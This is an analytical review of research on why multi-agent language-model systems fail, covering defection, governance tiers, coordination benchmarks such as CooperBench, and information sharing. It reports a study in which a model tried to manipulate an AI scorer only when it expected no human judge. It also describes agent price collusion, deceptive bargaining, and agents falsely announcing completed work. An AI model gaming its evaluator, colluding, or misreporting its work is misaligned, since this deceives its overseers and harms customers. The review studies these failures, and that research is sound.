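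Each configuration also ran on a single named model, so its agents were near-copies with different instructions. Copies may cooperate even when their payoffs favour defection. Hammond and colleagues describe the reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma expects a near-copy to make the same choice it does, it is in effect choosing between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the suppliers' game, these yield 2 and 0, so the agent shares. Not all decision theorists accept this reasoning, but if language models follow it, teams of copies will look more cooperative than mixed teams.

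Agents that share a principal, a task and a score have no reason to defect. Even if one did, the defection might go unnoticed, because none of the labels records intent.

### The inference in numbers

Language models might defect in 20% of the runs in which they would gain by it, or in only 1%. A company would want to know which before sending an agent to bargain on its behalf. If *N* is the number of runs, *p* the share in which some agent would gain by defecting, and *d* the share of those in which it does defect, then the expected number of defections is *N* × *p* × *d*, and the chance of finding none is (1 − *p* × *d*)ᴺ. The table gives the results for 1,642 runs.

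| Runs in which defection pays | Expected defections if *d* = 20% | Expected defections if *d* = 1% | Chance of none if *d* = 20% | Chance of none if *d* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.33 | 0.02 | 72% | 98% |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 0.08 | 19% | 92% |
| 2% | 6.6 | 0.33 | 0.14% | 72% |

Suppose one hypothesis is that models defect 20% of the time when defection pays, and the other is that they do so 1% of the time. If defection never pays in the studied runs, both hypotheses predict no defections, and more traces of the same kind would not help distinguish them. If it pays in 2% of the runs, or about 33 of them, the hypotheses predict about 6.6 and 0.3 defections respectively. Finding none would then be about 500 times as likely under the 1% hypothesis, and the traces would be strong evidence that models rarely defect when it pays.

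The figure 0.33 appears twice in the table because the count depends only on the product of *p* and *d*. Agents that seldom have a reason to defect but readily do so when they have one can produce the same count as agents that often have a reason but seldom act on it. Estimating *d* therefore requires finding *p* separately, by checking what each agent stood to gain.

The values of 20% and 1% are invented, but an experiment by Hammond and colleagues gives one real rate. They trained a small model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 made-up documents that mentioned tricks for manipulating language models, and then told it to write film reviews that would score as highly as possible. It tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when it expected another language model to do the scoring, and never when it expected a human. If defection would have benefited the Berkeley agents in 2% of the runs, and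 they had defected in 4% of those, the traces would have contained 1.3 defections on average, with about a one-in-four chance of containing none. The model was small and old, and the researchers had shown it the trick, so the 4% is only a rough guide to other systems.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that the chance of defection is the same in each, that agents defect only when they benefit from it, and that readers notice every defection. Many of the runs shared a task, a framework or a model, so the 1,642 runs provide less information than the same number of independent runs would. The assumption that readers notice every defection is even more doubtful. If they recognised only one in four, the expected number found would fall from 6.6 to 1.6, and the chance of finding none would rise from 0.14% to 19%.

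The experts could easily have missed strategic failures, because a new kind of failure would probably never get a label unless it appeared in the 150 traces they read without a preset list. If defecting would have benefited an agent in 2% of runs, and agents defected in 20% of those runs, 150 traces would contain 0.6 defections on average and, more often than not, none.

Small samples miss rare failures in practice. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels, then drew random samples to see how many labels each contained. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad category, but samples of 200 still missed about 8% of the detailed labels, and samples of 500 missed about 5%. The labels that took the most traces to find included poor information sharing and refusal to revise a position, both of which could conceal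 strategic behaviour.

Some defections might also have been recorded under a label that doesn't imply intent. If information withholding appears in roughly one Berkeley trace in thirty, as its share of the labels suggests, about 55 traces contain it. Six or seven deliberate cases among them would not attract attention.

This explains why the traces would contain no recorded defection, but it doesn't imply that defection would be common if agents had a reason for it. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' runs with several principals, for example, no model joined a cartel unless its instructions encouraged it. The lack of opportunity to defect makes MAST uninformative about *d*, which could still be low.

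### Who governs the agents

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) at Australia's Gradient Institute considered only agents that a single organisation configures and deploys. They wrote that most of the risk to organisations came from models that were not capable enough, and much less from models that could deceive people strategically. Many of their six failure modes are cases of agents "failing incompetently", for instance by passing an error along a chain without checking it. The exception is what they call mixed-motive dynamics, in which agents competently pursue their own targets at the organisation's expense.

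Their invented example is a retailer with two agents. One agent's target is to keep products in stock, and the other's is to avoid tying up cash in unsold goods. The stock agent increases its orders, so the cash agent delays them. The stock agent marks every order as critical, and the cash agent starts requiring the finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and runs out of some goods while overstocking others, although both agents meet their targets.

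These two agents have the same principal, but their payoffs conflict because the retailer gave them separate targets. So agents with the same principal can still have different payoffs. The Berkeley teams had no separate targets, so their traces can't rule out this kind of failure, even inside a single company.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, extend the analysis to agents that cross organisational boundaries. They sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share.

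| Tier | Who governs the agents | Failures that appear at this tier | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Miscoordination, and errors that spread from agent to agent | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept a common set of rules | Strategic and incentive failures, and failures of the shared environment | Each organisation, and whoever runs the common framework |
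| Open environments | Nobody has central authority | Harmful collective behaviour in large populations of agents | Each organisation, and many parties acting together |

Strategic and incentive failures are a new category at the federated tier. Reid and colleagues describe three kinds, in which agents bargain deceptively, use up a shared resource, or collude on prices. These can happen without a company intending them. The company may have promised to deal fairly, but whether it does depends on how its agent interprets the instructions while negotiating.

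The retailer's conflicting agents seem to belong to the singular tier, since one company owns both. But Reid and colleagues allow "organisation" to mean any unit with its own authority, down to a division or a team, so two departments that each ran an agent could count as federated. One of their examples of a shared-resource failure involves a single organisation whose agents draw on a daily pool of credits for a software service. Each agent spends freely on its own task because it has no reason to save, and all of them stall when the pool runs out. Strategic failure depends on whether agents have separate objectives, and who owns them is only a rough guide to that.

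The remedies differ by tier. A company that governs all its agents can fix a great deal by itself, for example by making them exchange structured forms instead of free text. When agents from several companies exhaust a common resource, a company that restrains its own agents loses out to those that don't, so Reid and colleagues list no remedy that one company can usefully apply alone. They recommend quotas, prices or rationing, enforced by the operator of the shared environment. These measures work largely by changing what agents stand to gain. Price collusion is even harder to fix, because the company that deploys a colluding agent usually profits from the collusion and has little reason to look for it.

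The tiers cover the failures that Reid and colleagues considered most important, and much of their evidence for the strategic ones comes from simulations. A company can use the tiers to decide where to look for strategic failures, but not to work out how many to expect.

### How often agents deal with outsiders

How much this matters now depends on how many agents deal with agents that serve someone else, and good figures are scarce. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also worked on MAST, surveyed people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. The survey covered 86 systems in pilot or full use. Of the 67 whose builders said whom the system mainly served, 52% served the organisation's own employees and 40% served outside customers. Only five (7.5%) mainly served something other than people. That category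 includes ordinary software, so the number that mainly served another organisation's agent could be zero.

Even in a random sample, five out of 67 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 16%. This sample wasn't random. The researchers recruited largely through Berkeley events and professional networks, and they warn against treating their figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The question is also a poor fit because it covers whom a system serves but not whom it deals with. An agent that buys supplies for an office has human users but might spend all day bargaining with suppliers' agents.

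Other answers in the survey suggest that deployed agents have little room for strategy. In 68% of the systems, an agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 16 used workflows with a predetermined order. In this respect, deployed systems may be even less able to show strategic failure than the Berkeley systems were.

Reid and colleagues drew on conversations in 2026 with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and companies that sell agents, and found that organisations often had several agents but rarely designed them to work together. The main exception was programming tools in which a lead agent hands subtasks to workers. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow duties, and often only one was active at a time. When one agent handed over to another, it passed on the entire context, which left little scope for misunderstanding.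 Reid and colleagues had not yet seen a company deliberately connect different agents across several business functions.

Some businesses have already automated their side of a negotiation. Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates for firms such as DHL and Ryder. The suppliers are still people, and so are most of the carriers. If they automated too, both arrangements would become mixed-motive games between agents. Pricing may already be such a game, since major retailers run systems that change prices many times a day in response to competitors' live prices. Two such systems can affect each other without exchanging messages, so a study of conversations between agents would miss their interaction.

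Agents with different principals also interact in less obvious settings. Two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar, each seeking the best time for its own user. Consumers have begun to send agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that pursues broad requests with little supervision, to customer-service systems that companies built for people. Reid and colleagues warn that a company in this position may still believe it governs every agent involved. Companies will therefore tend to underestimate how often their agents deal with outside agents.

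A system can have more agents without having more principals. The thousand agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem all had the same principal, as did the handful in ChatDev. As of mid-2026, agents that negotiate with other organisations' agents appear to be a small minority of those in use, though nobody has published a reliable percentage.

### Priorities while most agents share a principal

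This evidence favors fixing mundane failures first. If most agents in use serve one principal, then the Berkeley sample resembles current practice in that respect, which is also what makes it uninformative about strategy. The sample differs from deployed systems in two other ways, but neither gives an agent a goal of its own. Pan and colleagues found that 59% of the 22 systems for which they had an answer combined several models, often to save money or to handle speech, while the Berkeley teams used one. Deployed agents also stop for human checks far more often than agents on a benchmark.

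Suppose, as a rough illustration, that 5% of deployed systems deal with outside agents, that one in five of their failures is strategic, and that all systems fail equally often. Strategic failures would then make up 1% of all failures. An engineer who runs an internal team of agents would be right to spend the next month on specifications and checks rather than mechanism design, unless the agents have separate targets.

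The same 1% is a poor guide for an online marketplace or a competition regulator, because almost every case that interests them involves several principals. It also leaves out harm to third parties. When pricing agents collude, customers pay more, but this isn't logged as a failed task.

Strategic failures also take longer to prepare for. A company can rewrite its own agents' instructions in an afternoon, but a marketplace has to get its members to agree on rules of conduct, ways to identify each agent and penalties for misconduct before the agents start to bargain with one another. Some of the work on strategic failure therefore has to happen while such bargaining is still rare.

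## The case that game theory also covers teams with a shared goal

An engineer whose agents all work for one principal can probably leave mechanism design for later, but mechanism design is only one branch of game theory. Another branch studies common-interest games, in which agents share a goal but can still fail because each has to choose its part of a plan without knowing everything the others know or what they are about to do. People who think game theory covers such teams can accept that most failures in the Berkeley traces are mundane. They disagree with the mundane reading only about whether game theory helps explain those failures.

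### Picking files without talking

Suppose *n* agents each pick one of *n* files to edit, at the same moment and without exchanging messages. The team succeeds only if they all pick different files. If every agent picks at random, there are *n*ⁿ equally likely combinations, and *n*! of them (*n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1) contain no clash, so the chance of success is *n*!/*n*ⁿ.

| Agents | Possible combinations | Combinations without a clash | Chance at random | Chance after one message assigning the files |
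|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 27 | 6 | 22% | 100% |
| 4 | 256 | 24 | 9% | 100% |

Every agent here wants the team to succeed and can edit any file. Picking at random is still a Nash equilibrium. If three agents pick at random, the team has a 9% chance of success whichever file the fourth takes, so the fourth gains nothing by changing its choice. The 24 combinations in which each agent picks a different file are also equilibria, and the team always succeeds in those. Agents that all play best responses can therefore reach either result, and the payoffs don't determine which.

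Doubling the reward for success would not help, because all the files would still look equally good to each agent. This failure is mundane by the working test of changing payoffs or instructions separately. A single message fixes it, and each agent has good reason to follow the message, since taking any other file would cause a clash. The team needs to know in advance whose message counts. If all four agents send assignments at once, they face the original problem again, except that they must choose the same assignment instead of different files.

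Copies of one language model could do even worse than agents that pick at random. If four copies read the same instructions and all think the same file is the natural place to start, they will clash every time.

### Focal points, teams and the difficulty of planning apart

People can often coordinate without communicating. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked people to name heads or tails, telling them they would win a prize if a partner they couldn't talk to named the same side. Thirty-six said heads and six said tails. Two people drawn from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two people flipping coins. The prize is the same for either side, but heads stands out, and each person expects it to stand out to the other. Schelling called such an option a focal point.

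Programming has focal points as well. Two agents that must choose a date format can both copy the one the program already uses. Copies of the same model probably agree closely about what stands out, which helps them make the same choice but is a disadvantage when the task requires different ones.

A focal point is of little use when one agent knows something that the other doesn't. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner (1972) developed a theory of this case in *Economic Theory of Teams*. A team in their sense is a group whose members have the same payoff but different information. Let *x* be the true situation and *y*ᵢ the part of it that agent *i* observes. Each agent follows a rule *f*ᵢ that turns what it observes into an action, and the designer looks for the rules that maximise the expected payoff

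E[*u*(*f*₁(*y*₁), …, *f*ₙ(*y*ₙ), *x*)].

A message changes what some agent observes. Its value is the best expected payoff with the message minus the best expected payoff without it.

In the clinic's booking program, suppose the programmer thinks there is a 60% chance that the records put the day first. Without a message, it writes day-first code and is right 60% of the time. A message from the analyst giving the date format would make it always right, a gain of 40 percentage points. Suppose the analyst could also send the length of an appointment, but the program will read that number from a settings file. The programmer would write the same code either way, so this message would not help. If the time and memory each message takes up are as bad as a loss of five percentage points, the analyst should send the date format and leave out the appointment length.

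Finding the best rules is much harder when agents act repeatedly. Suppose an agent acts five times, chooses between two actions each time, and sees one of two signals after each action. A complete plan specifies an action for every possible series of signals. This takes 31 choices, so there are 2³¹ plans, or about two billion. Two such agents have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans, and neither can judge its own plan without considering the other's.

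Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein (2002) proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding the best plan for two agents that each see only part of the situation is NEXP-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a machine able to guess can solve in exponential time. No algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. When one agent sees the whole situation, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time. Planning for two agents is harder because their observations are separate, and if they could share everything they saw instantly and freely, they could plan as a single agent would.

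This result is about the worst case, and ordinary jobs often have an obvious plan that works reasonably well. It explains why engineers shouldn't expect a general method for perfect teamwork, but they would still need to measure how much agents lose by working separately.

### Two programmers and one program

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, January 2026) provides such a measurement. The benchmark has 652 programming tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four languages. In each task, two agents start from the same code, and each receives a description of one feature to add, which the other agent can't see. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines, but they overlap, and the researchers' reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of the tasks.

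Each agent works on its own copy of the code and can message its partner at any time. When both have finished, software merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged program passes every test, so both agents get the same score, as in a common-interest game.

The solo baseline gives both descriptions to one agent, which would also fail if the features were too hard for the model. Khatua and colleagues report about 25% success for pairs of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, roughly half the solo rate. Dividing their detailed counts by 652 gives slightly higher success rates for the pairs.

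| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Being good at programming did not make a model good at teamwork. MiniMax-M2 was the third-best programmer but lost the largest share of its solo performance when working in a team. The gap between solo and team performance was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when the programming is easy, though there is also less room for a gap on tasks that a solo agent nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

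On 46 tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Each extra agent cut the success rate by about a third, a smaller drop than for the random file-pickers. These tasks must have been easier than most, since pairs solved far more of them than of the full set. If each added agent also came with its own feature to build, the extra work would explain some of the fall. Separating the two effects would require a solo baseline with three or four features.

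In the version they presented at the Conference on Language Modeling in October 2026, Khatua and colleagues compared the agents with pairs of human developers working under the same constraints. The humans solved nine out of ten tasks and the agents solved three out of ten, which suggests that splitting such small jobs isn't a bad idea for everybody. On tasks where each agent could write its own feature alone, pairs of the best models still failed about half the time, which lack of programming skill can't explain. The human result also weakens any appeal to the worst-case mathematics, because the general difficulty of decentralised planning did not stop people here.

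### Messages about the wrong things

The agents messaged each other, and the model that did so most spent 20% of its steps on messages. Merge conflicts, which arise when both agents change the same stretch of code, occurred in 29.4% of runs where the pair opened with a plan, compared with 51.5% of other runs. Yet when Khatua and colleagues removed the messaging tool, success rates hardly changed.

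Their breakdown for GPT-5 helps explain why. With an ordinary merge, the combined program passed its tests in 20.4% of tasks when the agents could talk and 13.9% when they couldn't. The researchers then applied a simple rule that keeps both agents' lines wherever they conflict, and both figures rose to nearly 27%. So the messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a merging rule could repair.

In one task, two agents had to add settings to a function that groups items, for instance users by city. One setting controlled whether "CA" and "ca" count as different, and it had to be off by default. The other reversed the order of the groups. The agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about files and line numbers. One agent put both settings into its own copy to avoid a conflict and reported that the first was on by default. Neither agent noticed the mistake. Khatua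 and colleagues conclude that agents are good at agreeing on where to edit but neglect to agree on what the code should do.

The agents' instructions probably contributed to this. The instructions were to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line numbers, and coordinate line by line, with no mention of default values or how shared functions should behave. The researchers had refined this wording by studying earlier failures, and they judge that better prompts bring only marginal gains. But results from a prompt focused on line numbers don't show how much a prompt about defaults and interfaces would help. In Marschak and Radner's terms, the agents were spending effort on low-value messages and omitting a high-value one.

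### Whether a broken promise is defection

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs by hand and gave each a cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened in one run |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | One agent said where it would insert a block of code, and its partner carried on as if the block would not exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent promised a check at lines 100–104 and announced that its work was complete, but the merged code lacked the check |
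| Communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and got no answer |

With only 50 runs, the true share for commitment could be from about 21% to 46%, so the ranking is uncertain. The category also includes more than broken promises, such as agents that never made an agreement their partners could check. When a language model labelled the visible symptoms in all the failed runs, only 3.7% of the labels were broken commitments.

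Under the benchmark's scoring, an agent that leaves out code it promised fails along with its partner. It gains nothing by breaking the promise, so on that basis it isn't defecting, even though announcing success afterward makes it look like a cheat.

But the agent's own payoff might differ from the benchmark's score. Its instructions assign it one feature and say that tests will follow a merge, but not that it fails if its partner's feature fails. An agent that cared only about its own feature could benefit from overwriting its partner's code. Training might also have rewarded it for finishing quickly. In that case, keeping a promise would take effort that its partner can't observe, a situation that economists call moral hazard. A researcher could test both possibilities by changing the value of each feature, or the penalty for each step, and counting how many promises the agents keep. CooperBench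 varied neither, so defection remains possible but unproven.

If the payoffs really are identical, game theory has trouble explaining broken promises. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studies when a listener should believe a sender whose messages don't directly affect either player's payoff. When the two have the same interests, it is an equilibrium for the sender to be honest and the listener to believe the messages. So competent players in CooperBench would have no reason to mislead each other and good reason to listen. Agents that do otherwise are playing the game badly, and the theory will predict their behaviour poorly even where it is right about what they should do.

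The same theory does allow for one kind of bad outcome, in which an agent ignores its partner's reports because it expects them to be unreliable, and the partner then has little reason to make them reliable. Khatua and colleagues hypothesize that something similar happens because developers train models to distrust claims they can't check. That distrust is sensible when a user may be lying, but an agent working on a separate copy of the code has to rely on claims about work it can't see.

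Making the claims checkable would help whichever explanation is right. In some successful runs, agents drew boundaries at particular lines, or one agent set out two complete ways to divide the work and let the other choose. Myers's article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mentions screen sharing between agents and periodic checks on how well the code fits together. Both would let an agent see its partner's work instead of relying on the partner's description of it.

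### Acting on what a partner knows

In expectation failures, the largest group in the hand-read runs, an agent reads its partner's plan and then acts as though it hadn't. Several researchers suspect that language models lack enough of what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others know and intend.

Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for this failure in the Berkeley data. After setting aside 258 traces from AG2, in which the second "agent" merely ran code and so had no beliefs to track, they coded 242 traces that carried MAST's inter-agent misalignment labels. A trace qualified if it showed that one agent knew or intended something, that another acted without taking it into account, and that a better action was available. Only 39 traces (16%) clearly qualified. In a typical clear case, an agent needed a Spotify access token, and its supervisor kept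 supplying account passwords.

So most of what MAST calls misalignment between agents isn't clearly a failure to model a partner. The share also varied widely by model and framework. Of the 39 clear cases, 28 came from the 53 traces of MetaGPT running on GPT-4o, and none came from the 86 traces of MetaGPT running on CodeLlama. Sixteen percent is much lower than CooperBench's 42%, but Ishfaq and Melo required each trace to support a question with a definite answer, while Khatua and colleagues asked only for the most likely cause. CooperBench also gives every pair of agents a task where the partner's plans matter.

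Models can often describe what a partner believes but fail to use that knowledge. Ishfaq and Melo cite work in which leading models could report a partner's beliefs but scored 0% on the hardest tasks that required acting on them. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov report a related result by Agashe and colleagues, who had language models play cooperative games such as Hanabi, in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The models did well when everyone plainly had the same information, but struggled as the game required more reasoning about what others knew.

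If this is a weakness of the models, sending more messages won't fully fix it. *CoCoBench* (2026), a test of teams that plan physical tasks, compared agents that decide separately with a single planner that receives all their observations. Messages generally helped the separate agents but closed only part of the gap. In theory, free and complete communication would have closed all of it, but real messages are incomplete, and the receiver has to work out what they imply for its next action.

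### Newer models and better-organised pairs

Later CooperBench tests used newer models, and some used better ways of organising them. CooperBench (2026), a report published on the benchmark's own site in May, covers GPT-5.5. One agent working alone solved 56% of the tasks, while two agents sharing their work through git, the standard program for tracking and merging versions of code, solved 51%. That 5-point gap is far smaller than the 20-point gap for GPT-5, but the improvement can't all be attributed to the newer model, because the agents also had git and different software around them. On a sample of about 50 tasks, GPT-5.5 pairs solved 50% in one agent program and 42% in another, although a solo agent did about equally well in both.

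Git also led to a failure similar to the file-pickers'. In 32% of pairs, both agents submitted identical changes. They had kept copying each other's work until both had the same version, usually with only one of the two features.

In the same report, a team with a lead, a shared task list and a shared file for notes solved 61%. The lead merged its partner's work into its own and tested the result, so one agent was responsible for the whole. Merging and testing typically kept the lead working for more than two minutes after its partner had finished, about half the length of the job. The lead was also a single point of failure, since most of the team's remaining failures were merged programs that didn't run at all.

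Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark in *Relic* and rejected 183 of its 652 tasks, mostly because hidden tests required something the descriptions had left out or left open. For example, one description named a setting "compress", while the test called it "compression". In another task, the two features needed opposite defaults for the same operation, so no program could satisfy both. Two agents arguing over that task might have seemed to have conflicting interests, even though the fault was in the specification.

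On the remaining 469 tasks, GPT-5.5 pairs solved 59.1%, a solo agent 66.3% and the led team 74.4%. Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, solved 79.1%. In Relic, agents propose working rules after something goes wrong, the group approves or rejects them, and software enforces the approved ones. The comparison somewhat favors Relic, because it ran on a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Du and colleagues carried out the audit while testing it. On the 616 unfiltered tasks for which Relic had a verdict, Relic solved 63.0% and the led team 63.5%.

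A smaller test used Opus 4.6 throughout. Of 47 tasks, a solo agent solved 26, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using Relic solved 28. The difference between 26 and 28 means little. The fall from 26 to 13 is as bad as any in the original study, even though the model is newer than those tested there. Relic recovered the loss without changing the model, so the model could do the work in a pair when the pair was better organised.

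Capable models also seem to lose less performance as teams grow. Averaged over all the models in *CoCoBench*, success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 45.8% with three and 43.1% with four, a much more gradual decline than in CooperBench. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were comparatively stable, while the small open model InternVL3.5-8B fell from 16.9% with two agents to 7.7% with four.

Teams can beat a single agent when the job is big enough. Du and colleagues gave three models long software projects and measured the share of requirements that the finished program fully met. A single agent met 8.2% and an ordinary team of eight met 16.0%, though the team used 13 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). A better-organised team without Relic's rules met 14.1% with about a quarter more tokens than the single agent.

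### Whether a clearer protocol needs game theory

An engineer could fairly object that none of these repairs involved game theory. The file-pickers need a list of assignments, and the programmers need someone to merge their work. The human pairs who solved nine tasks out of ten presumably did so without using Marschak and Radner's work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats coordination as scheduling, with no payoffs or equilibria. Before the agents start, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will run at the same time. It then orders the merges so that an agent that changes a shared interface finishes before the agents that depend on that interface.

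The objection is right for much of this work. If the job divides cleanly and a designer can see how, calling the division an equilibrium adds nothing. Scheduling is harder when two changes belong in the same few lines of code, as CooperBench's features often do, and when nobody knows at the start which facts will matter.

The usual reply is that "write a clearer protocol" leaves open what the protocol should contain. CooperBench's own prompt was clear, detailed and carefully revised, but it instructed agents to share line numbers when the tests depended on behaviour. Team theory offers a way to catch this kind of mistake beforehand. For each fact that one agent has and another lacks, the designer asks whether learning it would change what the second agent does, and how much the team would gain. By this standard, a default value in a shared function is clearly worth sharing, while an exact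 line number often isn't, because merging software can sort out the lines.

The GPT-5.5 results fit this reply. In a trial on about 50 tasks, the team with a lead solved 62% with all its components in place, 42% without the shared task list, and 33% without the shared notes. Without the component that the report calls the "protocol", it solved 70%. On the full benchmark, removing the protocol made almost no difference to success and saved some time, because the lead stopped reminding its partner to tick items off the list. The team did well because its members could see the information they needed.

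Differences in information can also make comparisons between ways of organising agents misleading. Ao and colleagues argue that when one design gives its agents more context or more tools than another, a better score may come from the extra information, so the experiment can't show that the organisation was better. Following this argument, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov gave five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 agents the same tools and instructions and had them forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. That could easily be because 100 questions provide too little data, but it's a reason to look at what agents know before reorganising them. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) sets out a design that separates some of these factors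 for programming agents by varying whether they work in turn or at once, whether they know that a partner exists, and whether they can exchange messages or synchronise their code.

Team theory can also go wrong by assuming that an agent given the right rule will follow it. Du and colleagues tested this by giving a set of working rules to new agents that had no memory of why the rules existed. The agents' programs behaved correctly in 25.4% of cases without the rules, 34.6% with the rules as text, and 41.2% with the text plus software that enforced them. The text already contained everything the agents needed to know, so the further gain from enforcement came from making them act on it. An engineer who has watched agents forget their instructions would have expected this gain, but it would not have been predicted by someone reasoning only from the agents' payoffs and information.

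None of these experiments compared a protocol derived from team theory with one that an experienced engineer wrote by judgement, so the theory's practical value is still unsettled. It is probably small for two agents, which can tell each other nearly everything. A team of 1,000, like the one that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, contains 499,500 pairs of agents, and no agent can read what all the others write. A person or a lead agent has to decide which facts are worth sending to whom, and Marschak and Radner's calculation is at least the right one to attempt for that decision.

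## Whether agents that withhold help are unwilling or unable

A protocol derived from team theory specifies which facts each agent should send to which colleague, but it works only if the agents send them. Yadav and colleagues tested whether agents do so in a simulated company where they lose nothing by sending facts and can ask each other for exactly what they need. Some models still completed fewer than a fifth of the possible tasks. It is hard to tell whether those models were unwilling or unable to help.

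### A company where sharing is free

Ten copies of one model work together in a company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a quarter's sales figures, and each agent starts with ten that nobody else has. Each agent always has two open tasks, and each task requires four particular pieces. An agent that has all four can submit the task for $10,000 and then gets a new one. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can make as many requests, transfers and submissions as it likes, and it keeps a copy of any piece it sends. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the company's total revenue and to cooperate.

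Let *r* be the $10,000 value of a task and *x*ᵢ,ₜ the number of tasks that agent *i* submits in round *t*. The agent's own revenue and the company's revenue are

*R*ᵢ = *r* × Σₜ *x*ᵢ,ₜ and *W* = Σⱼ *R*ⱼ.

Suppose agent 1 sends agent 2 the last piece it needs for a task. Agent 2 can then submit the task, which raises *R*₂ and *W* by $10,000 each. *R*₁ doesn't change, because it counts only agent 1's own submissions and agent 1 still has the piece. Agent 1 should therefore send the piece if it is maximizing *W*, as instructed, but if it is maximizing only *R*₁, it has no reason either to send the piece or to refuse.

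For comparison, Yadav and colleagues programmed agents to request every missing piece from every holder, send whatever others requested, and submit as soon as possible. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so it completes two tasks every two rounds, and ten agents should complete 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks over ten such cycles. The programmed agents averaged 204 because, as pieces spread, agents needed to request less. The researchers used this average as the ceiling and ran each of eight models five times.

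### Automating one side of the exchange

A low score could mean that agents don't ask for what they need, don't send what others ask for, or don't submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues tried to separate these causes by automating either the requests or the replies. In one condition, software requested every missing piece from every listed holder in each round, and the agents decided what to send. In the other, software truthfully answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. They treat the first condition as a test of cooperation and the second as a test of competence. The table gives each model's completed tasks as a percentage of the ceiling.

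| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

o3's score rose from 16.9% to 94.9% when software answered requests in its place, but did not improve when software made the requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows nearly the opposite pattern, since it shares readily when asked but is bad at asking. GPT-4.1-mini does badly in both conditions.

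The o3 result doesn't fully rule out inability. When software answers the requests, agents don't have to send anything, so o3's high score shows that it can ask for pieces and submit, but not that it can send pieces correctly. To send a piece, an agent has to name the recipient, the exact piece and its value in a fixed format, while keeping track of who asked for what. The experiment shows that o3 has trouble with sending, but not why.

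The condition with automated requests has a more serious problem. Automation should help a willing agent, or at worst make no difference, but o3-mini fell from 50.4% to 17.2% and GPT-5-mini from 38.6% to 18.6%. Yadav and colleagues attribute any shortfall in this condition to agents withholding, delaying or altering information, but their appendix suggests that something else also went wrong. The o3-mini agents still answered 76.5% of requests, down from 94.6%, but they submitted only 60.7% of their ready tasks, down from 95.4%. The GPT-5-mini agents answered a larger share of requests than before (65.0%, up from 45.4%), yet they completed half as many tasks and also submitted less of their ready work. Selfishness can't explain why agents left ready tasks unsubmitted, because doing so lowers their own revenue as well as the company's.

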